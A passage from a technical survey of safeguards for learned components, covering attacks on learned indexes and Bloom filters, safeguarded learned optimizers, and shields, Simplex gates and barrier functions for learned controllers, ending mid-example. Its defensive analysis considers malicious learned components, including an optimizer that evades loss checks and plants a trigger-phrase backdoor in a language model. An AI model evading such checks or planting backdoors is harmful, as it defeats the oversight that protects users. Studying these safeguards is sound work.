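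There is still no good defence against the attack on the PGM-index. Filtering out unusual keys does not help, because the attacker's most damaging keys can be right next to genuine ones. Sato and colleagues also consider adding the attacker's keys in advance as dummies, but that would make the index as large from the start as the attack would have made it.

### Learned Bloom filters

A *Bloom filter* is a compact summary of a set, used to test whether an item is in the set. It never rejects a member (a false negative), but it sometimes accepts an item that is not a member (a false positive). A web cache can use one to avoid searching for pages it does not have.

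A *learned Bloom filter* puts a classifier in front of a backup Bloom filter. If the classifier accepts an item, the answer is yes. Otherwise the item goes to the backup, which contains every set member that the classifier rejects. Every member therefore gets a yes, so even a bad classifier can't cause a false negative, as long as it gives the same outputs in use as it did when the engineers built the backup. If they retrain the classifier and keep the old backup, the filter may start rejecting members.

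False positives have no such protection. A classifier that accepts everything leaves the backup empty and makes every non-member a false positive. With a less extreme classifier, the false positive rate depends on the queries, as *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) explains with an example like this one. Suppose the possible items are the numbers up to a million, half of those from 1,000 to 2,000 are members, and the classifier accepts that whole range. If queries are spread evenly over all the numbers, about one in 2,000 is a false positive from the classifier. If they all fall between 1,000 and 2,000, every query for a non-member is a false positive. An ordinary Bloom filter assigns items to bits at random, so a false positive rate measured on some queries also holds for any others chosen without knowledge of that assignment.

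How much false positives matter depends on what the filter is for. In a web cache, they waste time. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (2024) also discusses a filter that stores the addresses of trusted email senders, where a false positive lets spam through. An attacker can look for another false positive by slightly altering an item that the filter has already wrongly accepted, or by changing the features that the classifier relies on.

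*Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025), by Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, presents two constructions with proven limits on how often such an attacker succeeds in formal tests. In these tests, the attacker may query the filter and then has to name a new false positive. The constructions combine learned filters with ordinary Bloom filters designed to resist attack.

### Query planners

A database can answer the same query in many ways. For example, it can combine tables in different orders, or read a whole table instead of using an index. The query optimizer picks one of these plans, and every plan it can pick returns the same rows, apart from special cases such as a request for any ten rows. Limiting the optimizer to these plans in advance ensures correctness, so nobody has to check the result afterwards.

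The learned planner *Bao* (2020) leaves the existing optimizer in place and learns which hints to give it. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (2022) describes how Bao chooses among 48 configurations, which influence how the PostgreSQL database reads and combines tables. A neural network estimates how well each resulting plan will perform, and Bao sometimes tries a less promising one to learn more. If a hint works badly for some query, an engineer can write a rule to exclude it.

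A query planner that chooses only among correct plans can still choose a very slow one. Suppose a query must match two tables of a million rows each. Comparing every row of one with every row of the other takes a trillion steps, while building a lookup table from one and scanning the other takes about two million. Both plans return the same rows, but the first takes about 500,000 times as many steps. In a search of a sorted list, by contrast, a wrong prediction at most doubles the number of comparisons.

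Engineers reduce this risk by testing and by restricting the planner further. *HERO* (2024) criticises Bao's predictions as unreliable and describes a Microsoft system that tests proposed changes before using them and changes only one hint at a time. These measures made slowdowns less of a problem but also reduced the possible gains. They do not bound the slowdown, since changing a single hint can be enough to select a very slow plan.

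One way to bound the slowdown from a learned plan would be to run the ordinary optimizer's plan alongside it and stop as soon as either finishes. If each gets half of the machine and they do not otherwise slow each other down, the query takes at most twice as long as the ordinary plan would have taken alone. The bound is only relative to the ordinary plan, which may itself be slow if it relies on outdated estimates. The method also suits only queries that read data, because stopping a plan that changes records would not undo the changes it had already made.

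## Safeguards for learned optimizers

The lowest value of a function is usually not known in advance, so a program that minimizes the function cannot confirm that it has succeeded, whereas a database program can confirm that it has found the right record. The minimizing program can still compare two candidate points and keep the better one, which is enough for some strong guarantees.

An *optimizer* is a program that lowers the value of a function, called the *loss*, by changing the function's inputs step by step. The most familiar optimizer, gradient descent, computes the slope of the loss at the current point and moves downhill by the slope times a fixed number, the *learning rate*. In neural network training, the inputs are the network's weights and the loss measures its mistakes on the training data. Drone controllers also use optimizers, solving a slightly different problem every few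 milliseconds.

A *learned optimizer* uses a trained model to compute some or all of each step. Engineers train it on many similar problems to reach a low loss within a set number of steps. It can be far faster than a standard optimizer on problems like its training problems.

### Why learned optimizers diverge

Suppose engineers train a learned optimizer only on the function x²/2, whose slope at x is x. The ideal learning rate is 1, because it reaches the minimum at 0 in one step from any starting point. But on 3x²/2 the slope is 3x, so the same learning rate moves x to −2x. Starting at 4, the optimizer goes to −8, 16 and −32, doubling its distance from the minimum each time.

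Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, saw the same thing on a larger scale. They learned step sizes for reconstructing signals from noisy measurements, then tripled the signals' variance. The learned optimizers finished at least eight orders of magnitude further from the optimal loss than they started.

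A learned optimizer can diverge just because it runs for more steps than it did in training. In *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025) trained a network to take 30 steps on systems of linear equations. When they ran it for longer, it could diverge even on new problems from the training distribution.

### Propose, test, accept or replace

A safeguarded optimizer repeats four steps:

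1. The learned component proposes a new point.
2. The scaffold tests the proposal.
3. If the proposal passes, the scaffold moves there.
4. If it fails, the scaffold takes a standard step instead.

One simple test is whether the learned component's proposal gives a lower loss than the standard step. Suppose the loss is x²/2 and the current point is x = 4. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 leads to x = 2, where the loss is 2. If the learned component proposes x = −6, where the loss is 18, the scaffold rejects the proposal and moves to x = 2. If the component proposes x = 0.1, where the loss is 0.005, the scaffold accepts the proposal.

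The standard step always halves x, which cuts the loss to a quarter, and the scaffold accepts a proposal only if it reduces the loss more than the standard step would. After k steps the loss is therefore at most 8/4^k, whatever the learned component proposes.

The safeguarded run can still do worse than the standard optimizer alone. For example, the function x²/2 + y²/200 is steep in x and nearly flat in y. From (4, 0), the standard step leads to (2, 0), with a loss of 2. A malicious component proposes (0, 19.9), where the loss is 1.98, so the scaffold accepts it. From there, standard steps reduce the loss by only 1% each. After ten steps in total, the loss is still about 1.8, while the standard optimizer alone would have brought it below 0.00001. A program can rule this out by also running the standard optimizer separately from the start and returning whichever final point is better, but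 this takes extra computation.

### The first two safeguards and their proofs

*Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea for learned optimizers, adapting checks from earlier numerical methods. Its test uses the *residual* of a proposed point, which is how far the standard step would move from there. The residual is zero at a solution. The scaffold accepts a proposal if its residual is at most α times a reference value, where α is below 1. The reference can be the residual of the last accepted step, an average over earlier accepted steps, or the largest of the last few. Heaton and colleagues wanted the reference to lag because good learned optimizers sometimes get worse for a few steps on the way to a better result.

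In the example with x²/2, the residual at x is half the distance to 0. The reference starts at 2, so with α = 0.99 the scaffold accepts any proposal with a residual of at most 1.98. It again rejects −6 and accepts 0.1, but it also accepts 3.9, which the loss test would reject.

Their theorem applies to convex problems, whose loss has no separate valleys to get stuck in. The standard step must be an *averaged* operator, a blend of staying put and a map that never increases the distance between two points. The residual must also grow without limit far from the solutions. Under these conditions, the distance to the set of solutions tends to zero for any learned component. There are two cases:

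- If the scaffold accepts infinitely many proposals, the reference shrinks to zero and the residual shrinks with it, since standard steps in between cannot raise it.
- If it accepts only finitely many, then after the last one it runs the standard algorithm, which converges from any starting point.

The second case is much simpler than the switching problem in caching, where a fallback that takes over may first have to replace the whole cache.

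The theorem does not bound the speed of convergence, though. If the reference is the latest accepted residual, a malicious component can propose at every step a point whose residual is only 1% lower. On x²/2, cutting the residual to a thousandth of its initial value then takes 688 steps, compared with 10 for the standard optimizer.

Heaton and colleagues trained a learned optimizer to reconstruct signals in which about 10% of the entries were nonzero, then tested it on signals with about 20%. The learned optimizer alone diverged. The safeguarded version converged, and the safeguard activated only at steps 2, 7 and 12. In another test, they trained an image denoiser on one kind of noise and tested it on another, and the safeguard again prevented divergence. On a third problem, the safeguard never activated.

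The loss test comes from Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*. They prove convergence to the minimum if the scaffold can compute the exact loss and the loss function is smooth and *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upward at least as sharply as some fixed parabola in every direction. (The published proof for ordinary gradient descent inverts a constant and so misstates the speed, but convergence still follows.)

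Their experiments trained neural networks, which fall outside these assumptions. Computing the loss on all the training data at every step would take too long, so the scaffold ran both optimizers for ten steps from the same weights and compared the results on ten fresh batches of 128 examples. The learned optimizer had been trained on a tiny network that recognizes handwritten digits. On that task it was fastest at first but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps. The scaffold then switched to the standard optimizer, and the loss kept falling. On larger image-recognition networks of a different type, the learned optimizer diverged almost at once, and the safeguarded version did about as well as the standard one. The safeguard from Heaton and colleagues did not prevent divergence on these networks, which its theorem does not cover.

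In some long runs, the loss-tested optimizer became unstable. Near a minimum, the two candidates differ by less than the sampling noise in 1,280 examples, so the scaffold often picks the wrong one. Vítků and colleagues fixed this by using 2,000 batches per comparison and comparing less often. The safeguarded optimizer also diverged whenever it switched to a fallback whose learning rate they had set too high. If the learned component were malicious, the scaffold would also have to hide the comparison examples from it, or the component could propose weights that do well on those examples and badly on everything else.

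A safeguard can also correct a proposal instead of refusing it. *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki, 2026) does this for methods whose search direction is the downhill direction plus β times the previous direction. A small neural network sometimes proposes β. The safeguard moves any finite proposal to the nearest value that keeps the new direction downhill and not too long. For example, if the slope is 1 and the previous direction was +1, a β of 50 would give a direction of +49, which is uphill. Limiting β to 0.9 gives −0.1, which is downhill. An ordinary search then chooses how far to go. On 480 test problems, adding the network made all six classical methods more reliable. They needed a similar number of function evaluations but took longer to run.

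### Building the guarantee into the update

A test applied at each step can exclude good strategies. In one experiment, Martin and colleagues trained an optimizer that first moved uphill to build momentum and then reached accurate solutions sooner than the standard methods. The loss test would probably have rejected those uphill steps.

Their method needs no test. Each update is the standard step plus a learned correction, and the scaffold caps the correction's size at an exponentially shrinking limit. For example, suppose the standard step on x²/2 halves x, and the cap starts at 4 and halves after every step. Starting from x = 4, even the worst possible corrections leave x at most (4 + 8t)/2^t from the minimum after t steps. After 20 steps, that is 41 times further away than without corrections, but six more steps bring x at least as close as 20 uncorrected steps would.

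Martin and colleagues prove that this works for any corrections within the cap, provided the standard optimizer gets closer to the solutions by at least a fixed percentage at every step. Conversely, they prove that every optimizer that converges at that exponential rate can be written in this form, except irregular ones that keep moving between solutions. The cap therefore excludes no regular optimizer that converges this fast. Accelerated methods do not get closer at every step, so the scaffold can apply corrections only once every several steps, and the guaranteed speed falls slightly.

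This guarantee covers only long-run behavior, and a large initial cap lets the optimizer move far from the solution before it converges. A drone controller that has time for only 30 steps needs a bound on the error after the thirtieth. Sambharya and colleagues provide such a bound by learning only a short list of numbers, mainly step sizes and momentum values. For any given list, they solve an auxiliary optimization problem to find a number γ such that, for every function in a class, the error after the planned number of steps is at most γ times the squared distance from the start to the solution. Training then penalizes lists whose γ exceeds a target.

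The table shows their results on the task of telling images of one handwritten digit from images of another. Error is the loss minus the lowest possible loss.

| Step sizes and momentum | Certified γ | Average steps to an error of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (Nesterov's method) | 0.011 | 484 |
| Learned, strict target | 0.219 | 101 |
| Learned, loose target | 0.772 | 39 |
| Learned, no target | none | 31 |

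Setting a target for the worst-case guarantee involves a trade-off much like the one between consistency and robustness, and a loose target preserves most of the speed. In the signal experiment, where the uncertified optimizers diverged, a certified one finished with a sixth of the error of Nesterov's method. However, the certificate covers only one set of learned values, so retraining the optimizer invalidates it. In the digit task, the certificate also assumes a limit on the curvature of the loss, which Sambharya and colleagues estimated from the training problems.

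Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling*, obtain a weaker guarantee. They study problems with two groups of variables, which the standard method solves by fixing one group, optimizing the other, and then swapping. Neural networks replace the slow inner optimizations. The worst-case error after K rounds is at most

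ρ^K · (a starting term) + C · (ρ^(K−1)Δ₁ + … + ρΔ_(K−1) + Δ_K),

where Δₖ is the networks' error in round k, C is a constant and ρ is below 1. In the terms used earlier, this is a smoothness bound. Mistakes in early rounds fade, but if the networks' errors never fall below some level, the method may never get closer than a fixed multiple of that level. The scheme therefore does not converge for every learned component.

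In tests on reconstructing CT scans, the networks were 13 times faster than the standard method at equal accuracy, and up to 30 times faster after further training. On a second problem, filling in missing entries of a matrix, the learned method stopped making progress after about 14 rounds, and two standard methods overtook it at rounds 20 and 29.

### Statistical guarantees

If a worst-case bound is unavailable or too loose, a statistical one may still be possible. In *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, Sambharya and Stellato (2024) run an optimizer for a fixed number of steps on a sample of problems and derive a bound that holds with high probability for new problems from the same distribution. For standard optimizers, their bounds on tasks such as image deblurring and drone control were much tighter than worst-case bounds. For learned optimizers,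 they use PAC-Bayes theory to bound the average performance of a randomized version of the trained optimizer.

Such bounds allow arbitrarily bad results on individual problems. They also assume that problems are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Sambharya and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in control, where each problem depends on the result of the previous one. The bounds can also be too loose to use. Häusner and colleagues derived a PAC-Bayes bound on their method's distance from the optimal loss, but it was too large to be informative in both of their experiments.

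### Large neural networks

Learned optimizers for large networks have improved without such proofs. The earlier VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months to train but failed on tasks with more than 600 million parameters. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimizer on tiny image tasks in 4.5 GPU-hours, and it then stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. One reason for this stability may be that the surrounding code rescales each proposed update to a standard size before multiplying it by a user-set learning rate. This limits how far the weights move but does not ensure that the loss falls.

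The convergence theorems do not apply to such networks because the loss is not convex. If the loss is smooth and the scaffold can compute it exactly, the loss test still ensures that the training loss never rises and that the slope tends to zero, but the slope can also be zero at a poor solution. In practice the scaffold can only estimate the loss from samples, and taking enough samples for a reliable comparison requires a lot of computation, in addition to that needed to run two optimizers. Convergence in the limit also matters little when training stops after a preset amount of data.

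### Low training loss and good behaviour

Even a perfect safeguard on the training loss would not guarantee a good model. When Moudgil and colleagues trained an image classifier with several optimizers, it began to overfit with each at about 66% test accuracy, and with Celo2 its training accuracy went on to pass 80%. A safeguard that compares training losses would have accepted the steps taken after overfitting began.

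The test also misses harmful changes to any weight that does not affect the training loss. Suppose a spam filter adds up a weight for each word in an email, and one word appears in none of the training emails. A learned optimizer could slightly improve the other weights and set that word's weight to a million. The loss would fall, so the scaffold would accept the step, and the finished filter would block every email that contains the word.

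For this simple filter, the theorem of Vítků and colleagues suggests adding a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, so it has a single minimum, where the unused word has a weight of zero. Any optimizer that converges must end up there. Even with such a penalty, however, a large neural network has many different settings of its weights with nearly the same training loss, and the learned optimizer can influence which one training reaches. A malicious optimizer could favour weights that make a language model behave normally on all the training text but harmfully after a rare phrase. Comparing losses on held-out examples would reveal overfitting, but not a harmful response to a phrase that none of the examples contain.

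## Shields and safety filters for learned controllers

A program can usually undo a learned optimizer's bad step by returning to an earlier point, but a car can't undo hitting a wall. The guarantee for a learned controller therefore has to be that the system never reaches a forbidden state, and the gate must block a dangerous command while there is still time to do something else.

### Viable actions

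Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. Every half second, a learned controller proposes an action, and a gate accepts or rejects it.

A gate that checks only the next state would test whether the car hits the wall within the next half second. At a gap of 11 m it would allow "keep speed", because the car would still be 1 m from the wall afterwards. Full braking from there would reduce the impact speed only to 19.7 m/s. The crash became unavoidable when the gap fell below 40 m, long before this check could detect a problem.

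The gate should instead admit only *viable* actions, which break no rule now and leave the fallback, here full braking, still able to keep the system safe. Keeping speed for half a second uses up 10 m, and the car then needs 40 m to stop, so the gate admits this action only if the gap is at least 50 m. It would admit it at 60 m, but at 49 m it would refuse and the car would brake. Viability depends on the action as well as the state. Accelerating at 3 m/s² for half a second uses 10.4 m and raises the stopping distance to 46.2 m, so at a gap of 55 m the car may keep its speed but may not accelerate.

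Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, define viable actions in the same way. They also study gates that observe the state only partially or receive repeated proposals. These gates need a stronger condition. The designs below assume the gate observes the full state, and they differ in how they determine which actions are viable.

### Simplex and its black-box version

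In the Simplex architecture, a decision module predicts the state each command would lead to and allows the command only if that state lies in a *recoverable region*, a set of states from which a simple fallback controller can keep the system safe. Otherwise the fallback takes over until the system is comfortably safe again.

For the car, the recoverable region contains every state in which the gap is at least speed²/10. Few systems have such a simple formula. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note that engineers can compute a fallback and its region directly when the system's equations and limits are linear, but that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems.

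Their black-box version removes the need to prove anything about the fallback controller, which can itself be a neural network. The decision module always holds a complete backup plan that it has already checked. At each step:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a plan that begins with that command.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan would keep the system safe forever, it replaces the stored plan.
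4. The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

For the car, a plan might be "keep speed for half a second, then brake to a stop and stay there". This plan passes at 60 m but fails at 49 m, where the car continues with the previous plan, which is to brake. The car also continues with the previous plan if either controller stops responding or the simulation takes too long.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always follows a safe plan. This holds whatever the two controllers output. The proof requires plans that can safely continue forever. A car can stop by the roadside. For fast aircraft, which cannot stop, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that do not intersect.

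The researchers tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that start around a circle and all head for the opposite side. The fallback consisted of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system, which the researchers had adapted from two aircraft to many. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With a required separation of 1,500 feet, Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone failed again, while Black-Box Simplex kept a separation of 1,500.5 feet. The aircraft settled into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

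In a separate test with 12 simulated robots, the decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and every robot still reached its target without a collision. These tests are good evidence that the design can handle bad controllers. They do not show how it performs when its model is inaccurate, because the decision module used the same equations as the simulated world.

### Computing a shield by solving a game

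A shield is a gate that a program computes from a formal specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shields for controllers that learn by trial and error. They write specifications in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. A specification can be as short as "always no collision", the example in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

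Any violation of the specification must show up after finitely many steps, as it would for "the car never hits a wall." The specification "the car eventually arrives" does not qualify, because a car that is very late might still arrive.

The program then treats control as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation:

1. It combines the specification with a simplified, finite model of the environment, and marks every state that violates the specification as lost.
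2. It also marks any state from which the environment can force the game into a lost state, whatever the controller does.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no more such states.
4. The shield allows exactly those actions that are sure to lead to an unmarked state.

The controller can stay safe forever from every unmarked state, which is how *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state.

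Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre water tank. While the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 96 litres could therefore make the tank overflow, because the level could reach 102 litres before the valve can close, even though it can't exceed 98 in the first second. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Within these limits, the learned controller can look for the settings that use the least energy.

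A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the learner has chosen it. In the second case, if the learner receives the reward earned by the replacement, it has no reason to stop proposing forbidden actions. Good behaviour with a shield is no evidence that the controller would be safe without one. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield in place after training.

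In their simulated driving task, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield enforced rules about when to surface without changing the learner's performance. Computing the driving shield took two seconds.

Those problems were small, and the number of game states can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The 15 aircraft have 240 variables, and even two values per variable would give about 10⁷² combinations. One remedy is to leave out anything that does not affect the specification. The driving shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Another remedy is to compute shields while the system runs, as *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes for groups of learners.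 Black-Box Simplex avoids the problem by checking a single plan at each step, but it may miss a safe plan that the fallback controller did not produce.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given its model. It forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could turn that action into a violation. If the real inflow never exceeded 1.2 litres per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe, but the shield would still forbid it. The safety guarantee holds only while the environment fits the model. If a fault raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, the shield would allow the valve to open at 93 litres and the tank could overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because without one nobody can tell which actions are unsafe.

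### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* measures the remaining safety margin as a single number h, which must never fall below zero. The filter enforces the inequality

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

at every moment, where α is a positive number that engineers choose in advance. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The filter usually picks the command closest to the learned controller's proposal that satisfies the inequality. For many systems this is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

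For the car, a suitable h is the gap minus speed²/10, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If v is the speed and a the acceleration, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/5), so the inequality becomes

a ≤ 5(αh/v − 1).

Suppose α is 1 per second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. At a gap of 60 m, h is 20 and the limit on a is 0, so the car may keep its speed but not accelerate. At 50 m the limit is −2.5 m/s², half of full braking, and at 40 m it is −5 m/s², full braking. The gate described at the start would let the car hold its speed until the gap is 50 m and then brake as hard as possible. The barrier filter starts slowing the car earlier and does so more gradually.

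A larger α lets the car get closer before the filter intervenes, which is risky if the filter acts only every half second. With α = 4, the inequality allows the car to keep its speed at a gap of 45 m. Half a second later, the car is 35 m from the wall and can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore need an extra margin, or a version of the inequality that compares h at one decision with h at the next.

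A suitable h is hard to find. The gap alone does not work, because its rate of change depends only on the current speed, and the filter can control only the acceleration. Even with a sensible h, no available command may satisfy the inequality. For example, on a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it cannot brake as hard as the filter requires at 40 m. Mehmood and colleagues point out that such filters can become unsafe when their optimization problem has no solution, whereas Black-Box Simplex still has its stored plan.

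### Tests on physical machines

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built Simplex systems around neural networks for two real machines. They ran each network and its safety monitor in separate virtual machines on the same board, which provides the isolation Simplex requires.

The first machine was a pendulum that a motor keeps balanced upright. Nesti and colleagues estimated the region from which a simple fallback controller could recover, and the monitor switched to the fallback whenever the pendulum left that region. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the fallback took over, brought it back near the upright position, and returned control to the network. Getting an output from the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds, and the controller had to act every 4 milliseconds.

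This system did not have the full Simplex guarantee, because the monitor checked the current state instead of the predicted next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could in principle put the pendulum in an unrecoverable state before the monitor reacts. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

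The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor using a laser scanner. The monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle was near and to 1 m/s when it was nearer, and stopped the rover when the obstacle was very close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover in the bends, and the rover still finished the course.

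The rover also shows how trying to avoid needless stops can weaken a guarantee. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so safety zones wide enough for the rover's top speed would have stopped it needlessly many times. Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller, reasoning that the network could never command more than 1 m/s. This was an assumption about the learned component, and the simulated attack violated it. The rover got through that run, but a single run is little evidence about the worst case.

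The same pressure arises whenever conditions vary. A gate that assumes braking of 5 m/s² is wrong on a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s². If the car starts braking 40 m from the wall, it hits the wall at 12.6 m/s. Engineers could assume 2.5 m/s² everywhere, but the gate would then block "keep speed" below 90 m instead of 50 m, even on a dry road. If people respond by loosening the gate or switching it off, the cautious assumption provides no protection. It is better to measure the road's grip and adjust the limit, provided the measurement is reliable.

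Measurement is harder when the state comes from a camera, because a neural network may have to estimate where the wall is. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, and warn that sensor noise and uncertain perception carry over into the explicit world model that the checks rely on. If that model wrongly places the wall 60 m away, the gate will admit a fatal command, even though its proof is correct for a wall at that distance. Nesti and colleagues kept the camera out of their rover's safety monitor for a similar reason and relied on the laser scanner, which measures distance directly.

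### Safe and useless

A decision module that rejects every new plan is safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the module never interferes with the learned controller. The learned controller must always propose a command from which recovery is possible, the fallback must always find a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan.

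That theorem concerns good controllers. A bad controller can satisfy every safety rule and still make no progress on its task. If it always proposes braking, the gate admits every proposal and the car never arrives. The shielded learners in the experiments performed well because they were learning from rewards, and the shield did not guarantee their performance. Zhao and colleagues accordingly treat fallbacks without a competitive guarantee as only analogous to robust algorithms. Bounding the performance loss from a bad controller requires a separate proof.

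### Bounding the cost of bad predictions

*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) provides such a proof for a standard control problem. The system is linear, each step adds a disturbance, and the cost is a sum of squared deviations and squared control efforts. A learned component predicts the disturbances.

Suppose a drone is x metres from its target. Each second the controller moves it by u and the wind moves it by w, so its next position is x + u + w. The cost is the sum of x² and u² over time. If the forecast for the next few seconds is ŵ₀, ŵ₁, ŵ₂ and so on, the controller of Li, Yang and colleagues sets

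u = −0.618 · [x + (1 − λ)(ŵ₀ + 0.382ŵ₁ + 0.146ŵ₂ + …)].

The first term pulls the drone back to its target, and the second counters the predicted wind. As before, a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. Now suppose the drone is on target and the forecast is a single gust of 1 m.

| λ | Move before the gust | Total cost if the gust comes | Total cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full trust) | −0.62 m | 0.62 | 1.00 |
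| 1/2 | −0.31 m | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 1 (no trust) | 0 | 1.62 | 0 |

Because the cost is squared, setting λ = 1/2 gives the controller three quarters of the forecast's benefit when the gust comes and a quarter of the full loss when it doesn't.

In general, the ratio of cost to optimum is at most

1 + 2‖H‖ · min{(1 − λ)²ε/OPT + λ²/C, 1/C + (1 − λ)²S/OPT},

where ε is a weighted squared prediction error, S measures the size of the predictions, and ‖H‖ and C depend only on the system. The second expression does not contain the error, so it serves as the robustness bound. However, it does contain S/OPT, so large false predictions in calm weather can make the bound enormous. The bound also assumes a positive optimum, which excludes the case in the table's last column.

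They also prove that a simple switching rule can have perfect consistency and nearly the best robustness possible without predictions. The rule follows the forecasts until their accumulated error passes a small threshold, then ignores them permanently. This combination is impossible in ski rental. It is probably possible here because the controller learns each disturbance one step later and can correct for it, so it need not commit much before it has evidence. But even slight errors soon make the rule discard useful forecasts.

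Their preferred method recalculates λ at every step, choosing the value that would have worked best so far. As prediction error grows, the part of the method's bound that depends on it levels off. Another term grows as the disturbances and predictions vary more over time, so the method works better when they change smoothly than when they change erratically. In simulations of robot tracking and electric-vehicle charging, it did nearly as well as the best fixed λ for each level of error.

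Like any cost guarantee, this one does not rule out a crash. The drone can hit a wall half a metre from the target while its cost stays within the bound.

### A hard deadline and a bounded energy bill

*The Safe and Effective Use of Low-Assurance Predictions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues, 2023) presents a single algorithm with both kinds of guarantee. A processor must finish a job by a deadline D. Engineers have established that the job never needs more than W units of work, and a learned component predicts that it will need P. Running the processor more slowly uses less energy. If power is proportional to the square of speed, energy is proportional to work times speed.

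Suppose W is 100 units, D is 100 milliseconds and P is 20 units. Without the prediction, the processor runs at 1 unit per millisecond in case the job needs all 100 units. A job of 20 units then uses 20 units of energy. Running at 0.2 would use only 4, but a longer job would miss its deadline. The algorithm therefore sets an earlier, virtual deadline t:

- Until time t, the processor runs at speed P/t.
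- If the job is still unfinished at time t, the speed rises to (W − P)/(D − t), which is enough to finish any remaining work by D.

The user limits how much more energy the algorithm may use than the prediction-free rule. With a limit of 1.2 times, the algorithm chooses the largest t for which

P²/t + (W − P)²/(D − t) ≤ 1.2 · W²/D.

Here t is about 42 milliseconds. The processor starts at a speed of 0.48 and speeds up to 1.38 if necessary. The job uses 9.5 units of energy instead of 20 if the prediction is right, and 120 instead of 100 if it needs all 100 units of work. The algorithm saves energy on any job of up to about 47 units of work, more than twice the predicted amount.

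The job meets its deadline for every prediction between 0 and W, so the prediction affects only energy use. This separation is rare in the literature on algorithms with predictions. Agrawal and colleagues found that only two of the 28 papers tagged "scheduling" in an online index of the field considered hard deadlines. *The Safe and Effective Use of Optimistic Period Predictions* (Baruah, Ekberg and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to recurring tasks, again using a conservative value for safety and an optimistic one for efficiency.

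The deadline guarantee still depends on the job's size and the processor's top speed. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the processor can run at any speed. If its top speed were 1.2, the virtual deadline could be no later than 33 milliseconds, and a correct prediction would save 8 units of energy instead of 10.5. The limit W matters more. A job that needs 130 units of work can miss its deadline even if the learned component predicts exactly 130, because the algorithm accepts no prediction above W.

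## When a safety guarantee does not depend on the component behind the gate

Engineers retrain and replace learned components often, and a new safety argument for each version would rarely be finished before the next version arrived. Much of a gate's appeal is that the old proof should still hold when the component behind it changes. Wan and colleagues, whose definition of viable actions appeared in the last section, worked out when that expectation is justified, and one common way of building a gate does not qualify.

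### Retries and a 5% error rate

Suppose a delivery robot faces 50 corridors, all blocked, with a noisy sensor pointing down each one. When the learned component proposes a corridor, the gate checks that corridor's sensor reading. Engineers have tuned the gate so that it wrongly admits a blocked corridor 5% of the time. If the gate refuses, the component proposes another corridor, and the robot takes the first one the gate admits.

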